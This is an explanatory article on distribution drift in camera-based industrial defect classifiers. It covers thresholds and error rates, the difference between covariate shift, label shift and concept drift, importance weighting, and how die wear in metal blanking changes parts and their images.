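# Drift in industrial defect classifiers: die wear, part design changes and the loss of human inspectors

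## How a camera and a trained model inspect parts

Automated visual inspection uses cameras and software to judge whether manufactured parts are good enough for the next operation or the customer. People did this job first. Then came rule-based machine vision, in which an engineer programs the software to find edges or blobs in an image and compare them with an ideal pattern, and has to reprogram it when the product or the process changes. *Trimming the Risk* (Abbassi, Ben Braiek and colleagues, 2024) traces the move from these hand-written rules to deep learning, in which a neural network (a function with millions of adjustable numbers) gets its criteria from images that people have labelled as good or defective.

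The model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, while the factory around the camera changes. Tools wear, designers revise parts and new kinds of defect appear, but the model still scores every image at the same speed. Drift is any change over time in the images, in the true condition of the parts they show, or in the relation between the two.

### From the die to the review station

To make a stamped part for a car body, a press closes a die, the shaped tool that cuts or forms the part, on a flat metal sheet, giving it its outline, bends and holes. Most sheets come out right, but some split, some carry imprints, and occasionally one is missing a hole. Antiles and Talathi (2024) of General Motors explain in *Open Stamped Parts Dataset* that checking every sheet by hand is impractical because an inspector has to take the sheet off the line and examine its many holes, some of them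 very small.

In their set-up, a conveyor carries the sheet through a frame with 40 cameras, each of which may take several pictures as the sheet passes. Infrared lamps on the frame light the metal, and filters on the cameras keep other light out. A computer shrinks each picture to a standard size and runs the model on it. In the simplest kind of system, the model returns one score between 0 and 1 for each part, and the score is higher the more the image resembles the defective examples. The software compares the score with a threshold an engineer has set. A score above the threshold triggers a reject signal, and the line's control computer diverts the part; otherwise the part continues down the line.

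In the General Motors case, a missing hole looks like plain metal, so Antiles and Talathi trained their model to find the holes that are present. The software then compares these with the holes that each camera view should contain and counts any missing hole as a defect.

A rejected part goes to the review station, where a person or a second instrument rechecks it. *High-Throughput, High-Performance Deep Learning-Driven Light Guide Plate Surface Visual Quality Inspection* (2022) describes such a station for the plastic plates that spread light behind a screen. A lamp on the machine changes colour when the model flags a plate. An inspector, who may be covering several lines, walks over, examines the plate to check whether the model was right, and takes it off the line if it is defective. In the electronics system that *DVQI* (2023) describes, the operator sees the flagged defects on a screen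 and validates them if needed. GFT (2026), a technology company, advertises a robot arm that pulls suspected parts off a car assembly line and flags them for human review.

In all these arrangements, people look at the parts the model flagged, while the accepted parts move on without human inspection. Developers of inspection systems count this as a benefit. *Automated visual inspection of CMS HGCAL silicon sensor surface* (2023), on sensors for a particle detector at CERN, reports that the software can discard about 85% of the images as normal, so nobody has to inspect them.

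### Training a defect classifier or an anomaly detector

A defect classifier needs labelled images of both good and defective parts. Abbassi and colleagues studied two products, printed popsicle sticks and glass bottles. They had 1,212 images of the sticks, 700 with good prints and 512 with defective ones, and images of 597 good bottles and 598 defective ones. They kept a fifth of the stick images for validation and trained on the rest, starting from ResNet18, a fairly small network already trained on other pictures.

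Training processes the images in small batches. For each image, the network outputs a probability for each label, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. The loss is close to zero when that probability is near 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. An optimisation routine then adjusts all the network's numbers slightly to lower the average loss. Abbassi and colleagues allowed up to 200 passes through the data and stopped early when further passes no longer helped.

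Labeling images takes work. Five people drew boxes around the holes in the General Motors images, and two others reviewed each person's boxes. Examples of defects are even harder to get than labels. Antiles and Talathi put the chance of a missing hole below 1%, and their recording sessions captured none, so they digitally painted over 665 holes to create artificial examples. Vision Systems Design's *Next-Gen Machine Vision* (2026), an article from the inspection vendor SwitchOn, gives the example of a slower line that makes 1,000 units a day, of which 0.1%, or one unit, is defective. At that rate, collecting 300 examples would take most of a year.

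An anomaly detector partly gets around this shortage because engineers train it mostly or only on good parts. Training produces a statistical description of how good parts look, and the detector scores a new image by its distance from that description. One common design is the autoencoder, which compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from the list. An autoencoder trained on good parts rebuilds them well and unfamiliar marks badly, so the difference between the original and rebuilt images serves as the score. The CERN system combines an autoencoder with a classifier.

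SwitchOn claims that its detector needs about 200 good images and 45 minutes to set up, and no defect images at any stage. But according to the same article, engineers set the threshold using known-good parts and parts with planted defects. So they still need some defective parts, though no longer hundreds, to choose the most important setting in the system.

The two kinds of model also make different errors. A classifier whose training images showed scratches and voids may return a low score for a smear of contamination, because no defective example looked like that. An anomaly detector is more likely to flag the smear, but also more likely to flag a harmless new surface finish, because nothing in its training distinguished harmless differences from harmful ones. Published accuracy figures do not settle which is better. *Anomaly Detection for Industrial Applications, Its Challenges, Solutions,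 and Future Directions* (2025) lists 87.8% for an aerospace weld detector trained without any defective samples and 98% for a classifier of ceramic pieces in a stoneware factory, but inspecting welds and inspecting ceramics are different problems.

### Escapes, false rejects and the threshold

An inspection can pass a defective part (an escape) or reject a good one (a false reject). Recall is the share of defective parts that the inspection rejects. Precision is the share of rejected parts that are defective.

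An invented example shows how these quantities relate. A line makes 10,000 parts a day, of which 100 (1%) are defective and 9,900 are good. Recall is 95%, so the inspection catches 95 defective parts and misses 5. It also rejects 2% of the good parts, which adds 198 false rejects. The review station therefore receives 293 parts a day, of which 95 (32%) are defective. The reviewer finds nothing wrong with about two parts in three, even though the model rejects only one good part in fifty, because good parts outnumber defective ones by 99 to 1.

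For the same reason, accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is a poor guide. The example line's accuracy is 98%, but a machine that accepted every part would reach 99%. SwitchOn claims about 99.5% "real-world accuracy" across more than 50 plants, but on the line in its own article, where 0.1% of parts are defective, accepting every part would be 99.9% accurate.

Moving the threshold reduces either escapes or false rejects but increases the other. Suppose the scores of good and defective parts on the example line, on a suitable scale, form two slightly overlapping bell curves of equal width. The starting figures of 95% and 2% then put the centres of the curves 3.7 standard deviations apart, and the counts at any other threshold can be calculated from there.

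| Threshold | Defects caught | Escapes | False rejects | Rejects in all | Rejects truly defective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 98 | 2 | 495 | 593 | 17% |
| Starting point | 95 | 5 | 198 | 293 | 32% |
| Higher | 87 | 13 | 50 | 137 | 64% |

Moving from the starting threshold to the lower one prevents three escapes a day and adds 297 false rejects, or 99 for each escape prevented. This saves money if an escape costs the plant more than 99 false rejects do, which is plausible for a brake component but doubtful for a biscuit. No threshold can eliminate both errors while the curves overlap, and only better images or a better model can separate the curves.

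In *Region-Aware Multi-View Inspection Using Deep Learning and Domain-Informed Decision Fusion*, Krishnaraj and Chopade (2026) found that rules applied after the model can also help. They studied the inspection of fuel-injector needles at Bosch in India. The station turns each needle through 18 positions and takes two pictures at each, 36 in all. One model outlines small flaws near the needle's seat, and another classifies the pictures of the shaft. In a test on 380 needles, 104 of them bad, the simplest policy was to reject a needle if any picture contained a detection, which caught all 104 bad needles but also rejected 57.6% of the good ones.

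Krishnaraj and Chopade then added ten rules from the plant's existing quality standards. For example, the software ignores marks of up to 8 by 8 pixels. It also tolerates grinding marks of up to 40 by 30 pixels in some regions, but rejects the needle if one picture has more than five tolerated marks. With the same model outputs, false rejects fell to 10.9% and the system still caught all 104 bad needles.

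The improvement is large, but the figures would look different on a production line. A model with a true recall of about 97% could also miss none of the 104 needles. More than a quarter of the test needles were bad, compared with 1% of parts on the example line. There, a false-reject rate of 10.9% would send about 1,080 good parts a day to the review station along with the 100 bad ones.

The meaning of precision and recall also depends on what the model is trained to detect. In the General Motors study a "positive" is a hole, so a false positive is a hole reported where there is none. This error can hide a missing hole and let a defective sheet escape, so Antiles and Talathi weighted precision somewhat above recall when choosing their best model. Their baseline, trained on computer-generated images, reached a precision of 94.4% and a modified recall (with a penalty for "finding" the painted-over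 holes) of 67.2%. Recall that low suggests the model would reject many good sheets.

### Where factories use these systems in 2026

GE Appliances makes ovens and ranges at its Roper plant in LaFayette, Georgia. Assembly's *GE Appliances Invests in Automation at Roper Cooking Factory* reports a $118 million investment in the plant, including metal stamping presses, robots and new assembly lines. NPR's *'It can outthink me'* describes the cameras now throughout the plant. When one detects an anomaly, such as the wrong gasket on an oven, the system stops that part of the line and plays loud music, and people run over to fix the problem. The company says a halted assembly line costs $300 to $500 a minute, so a false alarm that stops the line for two minutes would cost $600 to $1,000.

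The plant still employs a lot of people. *GE leans into Lean manufacturing as its high-tech assembly line strategy* (Scimeca, 2025) reports that the assembly of the main oven tops went from 20 operators to 5 and that the other 15 moved to other lines. These were assembly jobs, so the numbers do not show what happened to inspectors. Bill Good, the company's vice president of manufacturing, told NPR that he does not expect AI to replace "large populations of humans" in its workforce in the foreseeable future.

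Krishnaraj and Chopade state that their needle inspection at Bosch runs in series production and takes 27.3% less time per needle than manual inspection did.

Food plants use similar equipment to check the bake colour of biscuits and the breading on chicken nuggets, or to find stray plastic in blocks of cheese. DairyReporter's *Is AI vision worth the hype?* (2026) is based on an interview with Yuegang Zhao of KPM Analytics, which sells such systems. Many plants take samples off the line for routine quality checks, and Zhao's main selling point is that a camera can inspect every item. He also claims, without giving figures, that the systems recognise foreign material more accurately than most human inspectors.

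His account of the drawbacks is more credible, because a vendor has little reason to exaggerate them. He says gathering training samples can take months, and an AI expert has to monitor the system frequently once it is running. Changes in lighting, condensation or a marked change in raw-material suppliers can affect the model and may require retraining. A system that is too sensitive also rejects good products along with bad ones.

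### What the validation score assumes

Before a plant uses a model, engineers test it on images kept out of training. The engineering team in Abbassi and colleagues' study aimed for an F1 score of 95% on these validation images and required at least 90% before trying a model on site. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision *P* and recall *R*, or 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). The stick model scored 93.2% and the bottle model 93.3%, so both went on to on-site trials.

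F1 depends on the share of defective parts in the test set. The example line's model, with 95% recall and 2% false rejects, would score 96% on a set with equal numbers of good and defective parts, roughly the split in the bottle images. On the line's actual output, where 1% of parts are defective, the same model would score 48%.

Recall and the false-reject rate do not have this weakness, but they share a more basic assumption with F1. Abbassi and colleagues point out that validation images can represent future ones only if both are independent draws from the same distribution. Validation estimates the model's error rates under *P*<sub>train</sub>(*x*, *y*), the mix of images *x* and true part conditions *y* at the time of data collection. The production line runs under *P*<sub>line</sub>(*x*, *y*), the mix today. The estimates carry over to the line if the two distributions are equal, but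 are not guaranteed to if they differ.

Even with equal distributions, the estimate can be rough. A fifth of 512 defective stick prints is about 102 images, and a recall of 95% measured on 102 images has a margin of error of about plus or minus 4 percentage points. The images also may not be independent. Two sheets that the same die stamped a second apart are nearly identical, and a random split will often put one in training and the other in validation, which inflates the score. Engineers can make the test harder by splitting the images by date, for example by training on March and validating on April. Even then, the score covers only the die condition, part design and lighting that occurred up to the last picture in the set.

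## The difference between concept drift, covariate shift and label shift

The training distribution *P*<sub>train</sub>(*x*, *y*) and the line's current distribution *P*<sub>line</sub>(*x*, *y*) can come apart in several ways, some of them harmless, and a method that finds or repairs one kind of difference can be useless against another. To tell the kinds apart, statisticians split the joint distribution into two factors, which they can do in either order:

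*P*(*x*, *y*) = *P*(*x*) *P*(*y* | *x*) = *P*(*y*) *P*(*x* | *y*)

Here *x* is the image and *y* is whether the part actually meets the specification, regardless of what the model or an inspector decided. *P*(*x*) describes which images the camera produces and how often. *P*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that a part with a given image is defective. *P*(*y*) is the share of defective parts, and *P*(*x* | *y*) describes the images of defective parts and, separately, those of good parts.

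### Which factor changes

*A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) defines each kind of shift by which factor changes and which stays the same. In covariate shift, *P*(*x*) changes and *P*(*y* | *x*) does not. Suppose a press shop buys steel with a matt or a glossy finish, has trained its model on both, and finds splits equally often on each. If glossy steel rises from 20% to 70% of production, the camera produces many more bright images, but any given image is as likely to show a split as it was before.

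In label shift, which Moreno-Torres and colleagues call prior probability shift, *P*(*y*) changes while *P*(*x* | *y*) stays the same. For example, a batch of brittle steel might raise the share of split sheets from 1% to 2% without changing how the splits look. On the example line of 10,000 parts a day, recall stays at 95% and the false-reject rate at 2%, but escapes double from 5 to 10 a day and total rejects rise from 293 to 386.

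In concept drift, *P*(*y* | *x*) changes. The simplest case is a new definition of a defect. If a customer who used to accept scratches up to 0.5 mm long lowers the limit to 0.3 mm, the press makes the same parts and the camera takes the same pictures, but parts with scratches between those two lengths now count as defective.

These definitions overlap, because a change in the share of defective parts also changes *P*(*y* | *x*). If an ambiguous image is 99 times as common among defective parts as among good ones, a part with that image has a 50% probability of being defective when 1% of all parts are defective, and a 67% probability when 2% are. Strictly speaking, label shift is therefore a case of concept drift. It has its own name because the appearance of good and defective parts has not changed, so an engineer who knows the new share can correct every probability by arithmetic. The term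 "concept drift" is more useful when it refers only to changes in *P*(*y* | *x*) that are not explained by a new defect share.

Moreno-Torres and colleagues also limit covariate shift to problems where the features cause the label, as a cardholder's behaviour determines whether there is fraud, and label shift to problems where the label causes the features, as a disease causes its symptoms. Inspection resembles diagnosis, since the split exists before the camera photographs it. Applied strictly, their scheme would class the move to glossy steel as concept shift, because it changes how good parts look without changing the share of defective ones. In *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*, Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues (2013) ignore the causal direction and look at whether *P*(*y* | *x*) has changed. This test is more practical for a factory because a defect classifier estimates *P*(*y* |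 *x*).

A defect type absent from the training data fits none of the definitions neatly. Suppose a punch chips and starts leaving a half-moon mark that appears in no training image. *P*<sub>train</sub>(*x*) is zero for images of this mark, so the training data provide no *P*(*y* | *x*) to compare with the new one. Label shift does not fit either, because defective parts now look different. Gama and colleagues list such novelties separately from the other kinds of drift. A classifier still returns a score for the half-moon, but no training example determined whether that score should be high or low.

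### When die wear is concept drift and when it is covariate shift

The same physical change can be either concept drift or covariate shift, depending on what the image records. Suppose a part fails the specification if it has a burr (a raised lip of metal along a cut edge) higher than 0.10 mm. The camera points straight down, so the burr appears as a bright band along the edge, and the model passes parts whose band is under 5 pixels wide.

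While the die is sharp, each pixel of burr width corresponds to 0.02 mm of burr height. As the die wears, burrs of the same width become taller, until each pixel corresponds to 0.03 mm.

| Width of bright band | Burr from the sharp die | Burr from the worn die | Model's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 pixels | 0.06 mm, good | 0.09 mm, good | Pass |
| 4 pixels | 0.08 mm, good | 0.12 mm, defective | Pass |
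| 6 pixels | 0.12 mm, defective | 0.18 mm, defective | Reject |

The specification and the model have not changed, but the probability that a part with a 4-pixel band is defective has gone from 0 to 1. This is concept drift, and it happens because the image does not show height.

Suppose the line makes 9,800 parts a day with a 3-pixel band, 100 with a 4-pixel band and 100 with a 6-pixel band, and that wear does not change these numbers. With the sharp die, 100 parts are defective and the model rejects all of them. With the worn die, 200 are defective and the model rejects the same 100. Recall falls from 100% to 50%, but the reject count stays at 100. The share of defective parts also doubled with the brittle steel, but there the reject count rose because the extra defective parts looked like earlier ones.

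If a laser sensor measures the height of the edge, *x* contains height as well as width. A height of 0.12 mm makes a part defective whichever die cut it, so *P*(*y* | *x*) no longer depends on wear. Wear now changes only *P*(*x*), by moving more parts to greater heights, so the concept drift has become covariate shift. The model could still make wrong decisions. Height and width always rose together on the sharp die, so a model trained on those parts could have learned to use width and ignore height. A model that had learned the height limit would still classify parts correctly.

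Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, give a similar example from a music streaming service whose model predicts which users will cancel. They distinguish a user's true activity, *X*, from the activity the service records, *X*\*. If a fault in joining two data tables makes active users appear inactive, the relation between true activity and cancelling, *P*(*Y* | *X*), does not change. But *P*(*Y* | *X*\*) does, because many of the users who appear inactive are active and unlikely to cancel. In the burr example, *X* is the true shape of the edge and *X*\* is the picture from above.

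Published cases seldom fit these definitions so neatly. *A Dataset and Baseline for Deep Learning-Based Visual Quality Inspection in Remanufacturing* (2025) describes a used cast part with slight wear. The model classified its rough surface as a defect, although the surface was still acceptable. The paper calls this concept drift, because features that accompanied defects in the training images did not accompany them in the test images. That term is debatable, because if a person could tell from the same image that the part was fine, *P*(*y* | *x*) for the whole image had not changed, and the model had learned too crude a rule about rough surfaces.

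### Why the kind of drift decides what can detect and repair it

No test on images alone can detect the burr problem in this example. The camera records the same mix of 3-, 4- and 6-pixel bands before and after the wear, so any statistic computed from the images, or from the model's scores for them, behaves the same on both dies. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) notes that changes in *P*(*y* | *x*) typically require labelled data to detect. A real worn die would probably change the images too, and a statistical monitor could detect that change. But the alarm would mean only that the parts look different, and somebody would still have to measure burrs to find out whether the model's decisions were wrong.

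Covariate shift is visible in the images, but it may do no harm. If the model rejects 2% of good parts on either steel finish, the move to glossy steel leaves the false-reject rate at 2%. If it rejects 1% of good matt parts and 6% of good glossy ones, the overall rate rises from 2.0% to 4.5%. A monitor that measures only how much the images have changed would give the same reading in both cases.

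Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, worked out when covariate shift matters for training. If the chosen type of model can express the true relation between *x* and *y*, then with enough data ordinary training gives the best result even when later inputs have a different distribution. If it cannot, the model can only approximate the relation, and training should favour accuracy on the inputs it will receive in use. With a moderate amount of data, the best choice lies between ordinary training and fully favouring those inputs. A neural network can express very complicated relations, but with only a few hundred images of defects it can easily learn the wrong one.

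*A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* (2026), on 3D printing, describes how a model trained under limited operating conditions can lose accuracy outside them even though the underlying relation is unchanged. The paper's monitor is designed to detect concept drift, but covariate shift can also affect it by exposing these errors.

Engineers can correct for covariate shift without new labels by giving each old image an importance weight:

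*w*(*x*) = *P*<sub>line</sub>(*x*) / *P*<sub>train</sub>(*x*)

The weight works because of a short calculation. Let *L*(*x*, *y*) be the model's loss on one part, for instance 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one. Its average on today's line is the sum, over all images and conditions, of *L*(*x*, *y*) *P*<sub>line</sub>(*x*) *P*<sub>line</sub>(*y* | *x*). Writing *P*<sub>line</sub>(*x*) as *w*(*x*) *P*<sub>train</sub>(*x*), and assuming that *P*<sub>line</sub>(*y* | *x*) = *P*<sub>train</sub>(*y* | *x*), turns the sum into

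E<sub>line</sub>[*L*(*x*, *y*)] = E<sub>train</sub>[*w*(*x*) *L*(*x*, *y*)]

where E stands for the average under each distribution. An engineer can compute the right-hand side from the old labelled images.

In the steel example, glossy images get a weight of 0.70/0.20 = 3.5 and matt images a weight of 0.30/0.80 = 0.375. The weighted false-reject rate is 0.20 × 3.5 × 6% plus 0.80 × 0.375 × 1%, or 4.5%, which is the true new rate. Weighting makes the estimate less precise. By a standard formula, 1,000 validation images of good parts, 200 of them glossy, give about the same precision after weighting as 390 equally weighted ones.

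Real images do not fall into two groups, and nobody can directly calculate the probability of a photograph. Moreno-Torres and colleagues describe a way around this for unevenly selected training data. An engineer trains a second classifier to predict which examples entered the training set, and derives the weights from its probabilities. These have to be accurate, but many algorithms produce probabilities that are too close to 0 or 1. The method also fails where *P*<sub>train</sub>(*x*) is zero, because no weight can make up for a half-moon mark that appears in none of the old images.

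Importance weighting fails under concept drift because it assumes that *P*(*y* | *x*) is unchanged. In the burr example, the mix of images is the same, so every weight is 1 and the weighted validation recall stays at 100% even though actual recall has fallen to 50%. Leest and colleagues tested the method on their streaming data by estimating the model's F1 score after simulated changes. When users really became less active, the weighted estimate was off by 0.01 on average, compared with 0.12 for assuming no change. When the simulated data fault only made users look less active, weighting did worse than assuming no change, with an error of 0.16 compared with 0.09. An engineer looking only at the recorded activity could not have told the two situations apart.

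For label shift there are separate corrections. Garg, Wu and colleagues, in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, compare two main ways to estimate the new share of each label, one of which uses the model's known error rates. For the example line, the calculation is

share of defective parts = (reject rate − 2%) / (95% − 2%)

After the brittle steel arrives, the model rejects 386 of 10,000 parts, and the formula correctly estimates that 2% are defective. The line would also reject 386 parts if the defect share stayed at 1% but glare from a new lamp raised the false-reject rate to 2.94%. The formula would still give 2%, which would be wrong because the glare would have changed how good parts look.

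After concept drift, some of the old labels are wrong. The training images with 4-pixel bands are labelled "good", and weighting an image does not change its label, so someone has to measure new parts from the worn die. The opposite mistake is to treat covariate shift as concept drift. Oliveira, Minku and Oliveira (2021), in *Tackling virtual and real concept drifts*, warn that strategies for a changed *P*(*y* | *x*) may not be the best for a changed *P*(*x*), where the true boundary between the classes has not moved. For example, if the press shop deleted its old images after switching to glossy steel, it would lose labels that were still correct.

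Both *P*(*x*) and *P*(*y* | *x*) can change at once. Moreno-Torres and colleagues set this case aside because they considered it rarer than the others and impossible to solve. Calling it impossible is reasonable if the plant has no labels from the current line, but with enough new labels it can train on current parts whatever has changed. The claim of rarity looks doubtful for a stamping line, where a worn edge may well change both the images and the probability that a given image shows a defect.

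### Sudden, gradual, incremental and recurring drift

Drift also differs in how it unfolds over time. In sudden drift, one distribution replaces another at a single moment. Gama and colleagues give the example of a chemical plant that replaces a sensor with one calibrated differently. A new lens on an inspection camera could have the same effect.

In gradual drift, two distributions coexist for a while and the new one becomes more common:

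*P*<sub>t</sub>(*x*, *y*) = (1 − *a*<sub>t</sub>) *P*<sub>old</sub>(*x*, *y*) + *a*<sub>t</sub> *P*<sub>new</sub>(*x*, *y*)

Here *a*<sub>t</sub> is the share of parts that come from the new distribution, and it rises from 0 to 1. This could happen if a plant gradually moved production from a sharp die to an older, worn one. When the worn die makes 5% of the parts, one 4-pixel part in twenty is defective, and a person checking the labels might take it for a labeling error. Žliobaitė's *Learning under Concept Drift* (2010) warns that the first examples from a new source are easy to confuse with random noise. If the plant records which die made each part and adds that to *x*, the confusion disappears, because a 4-pixel band has a fixed meaning for each die and only the mix of dies changes.

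In incremental drift, the distribution passes through many intermediate states. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) describes it as a smooth change in the parameters of the process that generates the data. Die wear is a natural example, but the resulting errors need not grow smoothly. Suppose the burr height per pixel rises evenly from 0.020 to 0.030 mm over 100,000 strokes of the press. After 50,000 strokes, each pixel corresponds to 0.025 mm, so a 4-pixel band reaches the limit of 0.10 mm. The model judges every 4-pixel part correctly until then, but every later one is an escape. Real burrs vary from part to part, which would spread this jump in errors over a longer period.

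In recurring drift, an earlier distribution returns. For example, regrinding the die could bring the burr height back to 4 pixels (at 0.02 mm per pixel), and a model adjusted to the worn die would then reject these good parts. A single sheet that enters the press crooked is an outlier, not drift, because the next sheet is normal.

Researchers define "gradual" and "incremental" drift differently. Žliobaitė found that "gradual" was used both for drift with two coexisting sources and for drift in a long series of small steps, and kept the word for drift with coexisting sources. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) instead defines gradual drift by a limit on how much the distribution may change within a given period, and incremental drift by steady progress from the old state to the new one. Under those definitions, steady die wear is both gradual and incremental. *Learner-based Concept Drift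 Detection* (2026) reports that some researchers still treat incremental drift as a variant of gradual drift.

### The disagreement over the term "concept drift"

Manufacturing papers also disagree about what counts as concept drift. Jourdan, Sen and colleagues (2021), in *On The Reliability Of Machine Learning Applications In Manufacturing Environments*, use the term for any difference between the joint distributions in training and in use. They list tool wear, new product configurations, the time of day and recalibrated sensors among its causes. Tripathi, Muhr and colleagues (2020), in *Ensuring the Robustness and Reliability of Data-Driven Knowledge Discovery Models in Production*, describe it more loosely as "when the data change over time". The 3D-printing paper uses it only for changes in *P*(*y* | *x*), which can make a previously correct model wrong. The move to glossy steel is therefore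 concept drift under Jourdan and colleagues' definition, but not under the 3D-printing paper's narrower one.

Gama and colleagues call any change in the joint distribution concept drift, and a change in *P*(*y* | *x*) "real" concept drift, whether or not *P*(*x*) also changes. They call a change in *P*(*x*) "virtual" drift, but found several other meanings of that term. Widmer and Kubat, who introduced it in 1993, meant a change that appears because the data represent the world incompletely, while the concept itself stays the same. The burr example is virtual drift in this sense, because the specification never changed and the image does not show height, but it is real drift under Gama and colleagues' definition.

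The names multiply further in two other papers. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) tabulates competing terms for each kind of drift, and *A Representation Learning Approach to Feature Drift Detection in Wireless Networks* (2025) records a scheme that numbers the kinds as "source 1" to "source 3" concept drift. Together with the terms in Moreno-Torres and colleagues and in Gama and colleagues, they give this partial list:

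| What changes | Names in use |
|---|---|
| Which images occur, but not what each one means | Covariate shift, virtual drift, feature drift, data drift, source 1 concept drift, population drift |
| What a given image means | Concept drift, real concept drift, concept shift, conditional change, source 2 concept drift, population drift |
| The share of defective parts, but not how good or defective parts look | Label shift, prior probability shift |
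| Anything in the joint distribution | Dataset shift, concept drift |

"Population drift" appears in two rows because different authors use it for opposite things. Moreno-Torres and colleagues found a published definition of covariate shift in which *P*(*y* | *x*) changes, although the term usually means that it stays constant. They wrote their paper to end this confusion, but it defines prior probability shift inconsistently. The formal definition holds *P*(*x* | *y*) constant, while the closing summary holds *P*(*y* | *x*) constant. With *P*(*y* | *x*) constant, the share of defective parts can change only if *P*(*x*) changes, so the version in the summary is a special case of covariate shift.

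The ambiguity matters when a plant buys software, because a product that offers "concept drift detection" may only compare new images with old ones, and would then miss the burrs in the constructed example. A buyer can check which kind it is by asking whether the software needs newly labelled parts.

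## How die wear changes parts and their images

A die wears slightly with every part it makes. The difference between one part and the next is too small to see, but over tens of thousands of strokes the edges, surfaces and dimensions of the parts change, and so do their images. Researchers have measured this most closely in blanking, where a press cuts the whole outline of a part from a metal sheet in one stroke.

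### The four zones of a cut edge

In blanking, a punch pushes the sheet into an opening in the die that is slightly wider than the punch. The gap on each side is the clearance, which engineers state as a percentage of the sheet's thickness. Conventional cutting uses clearances of 3% to 15%, according to *The Effects of Tool Wear on the Accuracy of Complex Geometry* (2025).

The Fabricator, a trade magazine, describes how the edge forms. The punch first drags the sheet down into the gap between punch and die, which rounds the edge of the part (rollover). It then shears through some of the thickness, and rubbing against the tool leaves a smooth, shiny band (the shear or burnish zone). The remaining metal cracks, leaving a dull, rough band (the fracture or rupture zone), and the burr sticks out at the end of the cut. The usual target for mild steel is a burr height below 10% of the sheet's thickness,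 according to AHSS Insights' *Cutting, Blanking, Shearing & Trimming*, a steel-industry guide.

A camera image of the edge from the side shows these zones as bands of different brightness, so the image changes when wear changes the widths of the zones.

### How punches wear

In abrasion, hard particles in the sheet grind metal off the punch and round its cutting edge. In adhesion, which press shops call galling, bits of the sheet stick to the side of the punch under pressure. *A Review of Methods for Increasing the Durability of Hot Forging Tools* describes similar build-up on hot-forging tools, which causes scratches and tears in the parts. According to earlier research cited in *Workpiece image-based tool wear classification in blanking processes* (Molitor, Kubik and colleagues, 2022), sheet with a tensile strength above 600 MPa tends to abrade the tip of the punch, while sheet below 350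 MPa tends to stick to its sides.

Punches also chip. Repeated impacts open small cracks at the cutting edge, and eventually a piece breaks off.

Kumar Sundarajan, Şelte and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of wear behavior of powder metallurgy tools in shear cutting*, measured wear over 108,000 strokes. They used 10 mm square punches of three tool steels to cut electrical steel 1 mm thick, with clearances of 8% and 16%. The edge radius, a measure of how rounded the cutting edge is, grew from 0.015 mm to between about 0.028 and 0.056 mm, depending on the tool steel and the clearance. Chipping progressed much less steadily. At one corner of one punch, the chip was 0.08 mm deep on average after 81,000 strokes and 1.0 mm deep after 108,000. A plant that expects only slow die wear could therefore see a sudden change in its parts.

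The number of parts a tool can make before it needs attention varies widely. *The Effects of Tool Wear on the Accuracy of Complex Geometry* compared two dies cutting the same part from tin-coated steel 0.50 mm thick. The die with 3% clearance had to stop after 26,000 parts because the burrs on its parts were too high, while the die with 5% clearance made 120,000. The paper gives the burr limit as 0.075 mm in one sentence and 0.085 mm in the next, but the first die's highest burr, 0.089 mm, exceeded both.

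Wear sometimes makes a punch's cutting edge sharper instead of rounder. In *Punching of Ultra-High-Strength Spring Strips*, Winter, Richter and colleagues (2022) ran punches of three materials for up to a million strokes. On the high-speed steel punches, metal wore away right beside the cutting edge, which reduced the edge radius. Punches of all three materials still cut well at the end. Stroke count alone is therefore a poor guide to how a punch affects the parts.

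### What a worn edge does to the part

A sharp edge concentrates the force on a narrow line, and the sheet cracks along that line. An edge rounded by wear spreads the force, so the sheet bends further before it shears, which increases the rollover. The crack also starts slightly up the side of the punch instead of at its tip, and the metal between those two points stays on the part as a taller burr.

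Kumar Sundarajan and colleagues cut through sample edges, polished them and measured the zones under a microscope. For one tool steel at 8% clearance, they found these shares of the sheet's thickness:

| Strokes | Rollover | Shear zone | Fracture zone | Burr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New punch | 18.2% | 50.2% | 30.9% | 0.6% |
| 45,000 | 20.5% | 42.5% | 35.4% | 1.1% |
| 81,000 | 22.0% | 43.2% | 33.3% | 1.9% |
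| 108,000 | 21.5% | 41.6% | 35.5% | 0.8% |

The shiny band lost about a sixth of its width, mostly in the first 45,000 strokes. The burr tripled and then shrank, but stayed well below the 10% target. With the same tool steel at 16% clearance, the burr reached nearly 8% by 45,000 strokes.

Other research found the opposite effect on the shiny band. Molitor and colleagues cite a study in which rounding the edge made the band wider, and in their own images its share grew with wear up to an edge radius of about 0.20 mm. The tin-plate study suggests a possible explanation. Wear also removes metal from the sides of the punch and die, which increases the clearance, and a larger clearance makes the band narrower. In the longer-lasting die, the clearance grew from 5% to 7.2%. Rounding would then widen the band while the larger clearance narrowed it, and the net effect would depend on the tool. An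 engineer who wants to use the band as a sign of wear would first have to find out whether it widens or narrows on that particular die.

### Can a network see the wear in a photograph?

Molitor and colleagues tested whether a neural network can determine how worn a punch is from photographs of the parts. Wearing punches out in production would have taken too long, so they machined the edges of 16 punches to fixed radii, one of 0 mm and the rest from 0.10 to 0.80 mm in steps of 0.05 mm. They used these punches to cut 1,860 round workpieces from steel 2 mm thick. A camera on a rigid mount photographed each workpiece four times from an oblique side view, at 90-degree intervals, producing 7,440 images.

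The researchers compared 27 networks already trained on other images and chose MobileNet, a small network originally designed for smartphones. They retrained its last 24 layers and built a second network themselves. Each network had to assign an image to one of the 16 radii, so random guessing would be right about 6% of the time. The test set had 64 images per radius, and no workpiece appeared in both the training and the test images. Averaged over 100 training runs, MobileNet classified 98.94% of the test images correctly, and the researchers' own network 98.80%.

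About nine in ten of MobileNet's errors involved punches with radii of 0.55 mm or more:

| True radius | Correct | Most common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 mm | 98.0% | 0.60 mm (2.0%) |
| 0.60 mm | 96.9% | 0.70 mm (2.4%) |
| 0.65 mm | 98.2% | 0.55 mm (0.9%) |
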